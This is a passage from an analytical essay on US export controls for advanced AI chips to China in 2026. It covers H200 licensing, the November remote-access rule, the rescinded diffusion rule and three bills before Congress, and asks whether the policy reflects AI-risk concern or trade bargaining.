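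Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The small number of exports therefore does not seem to reflect caution at the top of his agency.

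China's government was delaying the chips as well. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on Nvidia's.

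### Lost concern or trade bargaining?

The H200 decision loosened the part of the 2022 rule that military motives explain least well. The administration kept its restrictions on supercomputers, chip factories and military buyers, but ordinary Chinese companies could now apply for fast training chips with some chance of approval. One would expect this if the near-ban on training chips had depended on Ben Buchanan's small group of officials, who had since left the government.

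Trade bargaining explains the decision at least as well. Lutnick had openly tied the H20 to rare earths, and the government was taking a share of the revenue. When the Treasury accused the Commerce Department in November 2026 of being slow to restrict exports to a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He was about to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. A government that cared a lot about computing power might still trade some of it for something it wanted more.

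Trump's decisions are therefore weak evidence either way. They do show that the strictness of the controls depended on who was president and what else that president wanted from Beijing.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The administration tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, a few days after Huang resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced chips if it rents a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for most buyers with headquarters in the United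 States.

In 2023 BIS asked the public about cloud customers from any country who were training very large models. Three years later it regulated only customers from the embargoed countries. This narrower scope fits military and competitive motives better than concern about AI risk.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The announcement renamed AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". Superintelligence had for decades been a favourite subject of people worried about AI risk, but BIS used the word as a label for American products and did not warn about what a superintelligence might do. The announcement also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had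 written and directed the rule.

In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The Trump administration had thus removed nearly everything that fitted AI risk concern: reporting by developers, worldwide limits on large clusters and the control on weights. It kept or extended the measures aimed at China, including the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. This suggests that the two sets of measures had different supporters. However, the dropped measures would have been easier to remove whatever their purpose, because they were newer and less popular with industry and allies, and companies had never had to comply with the diffusion rule's main provisions.

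### Licences and bills in December 2026

The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Export | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200 and slower chips to buyers in China | Case-by-case review |
| Faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence required |
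| Weights of closed AI models | No specific control |

Nvidia may not use its export permission. Technopolis News reported that Colette Kress, then acting chief executive, said on 17 November that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said that "national security dynamics" were changing Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang returned as chief executive within two weeks of resigning.

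Congress is trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The most important bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 under case-by-case review. Another, the MATCH Act, would press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Congress has not yet voted on the final text.

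Supporters of such bills make arguments about China and Nvidia that don't depend on any fear of AI itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican whose bill on remote access has passed the House, complained that China could "access our tech through the cloud". Warren accused Nvidia of putting profit before national security, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the provisions (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). After the scandal over Huang, many Republicans joined Democrats in demanding tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

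The third bill, the Chip Security Act, has a more mixed background. It would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips had been diverted, such as location checks or regular inspections. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that had published Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird's smuggling report, proposed checking the location of AI chips. Researchers worried about AI risk may therefore have influenced some of the bill's content, even if members of Congress vote for it to stop smuggling to China.

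At least one supporter of stricter enforcement who shares that worry thinks the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled inspection, and that some of the bill's deadlines fall later than when Rehman expects very powerful AI to arrive.
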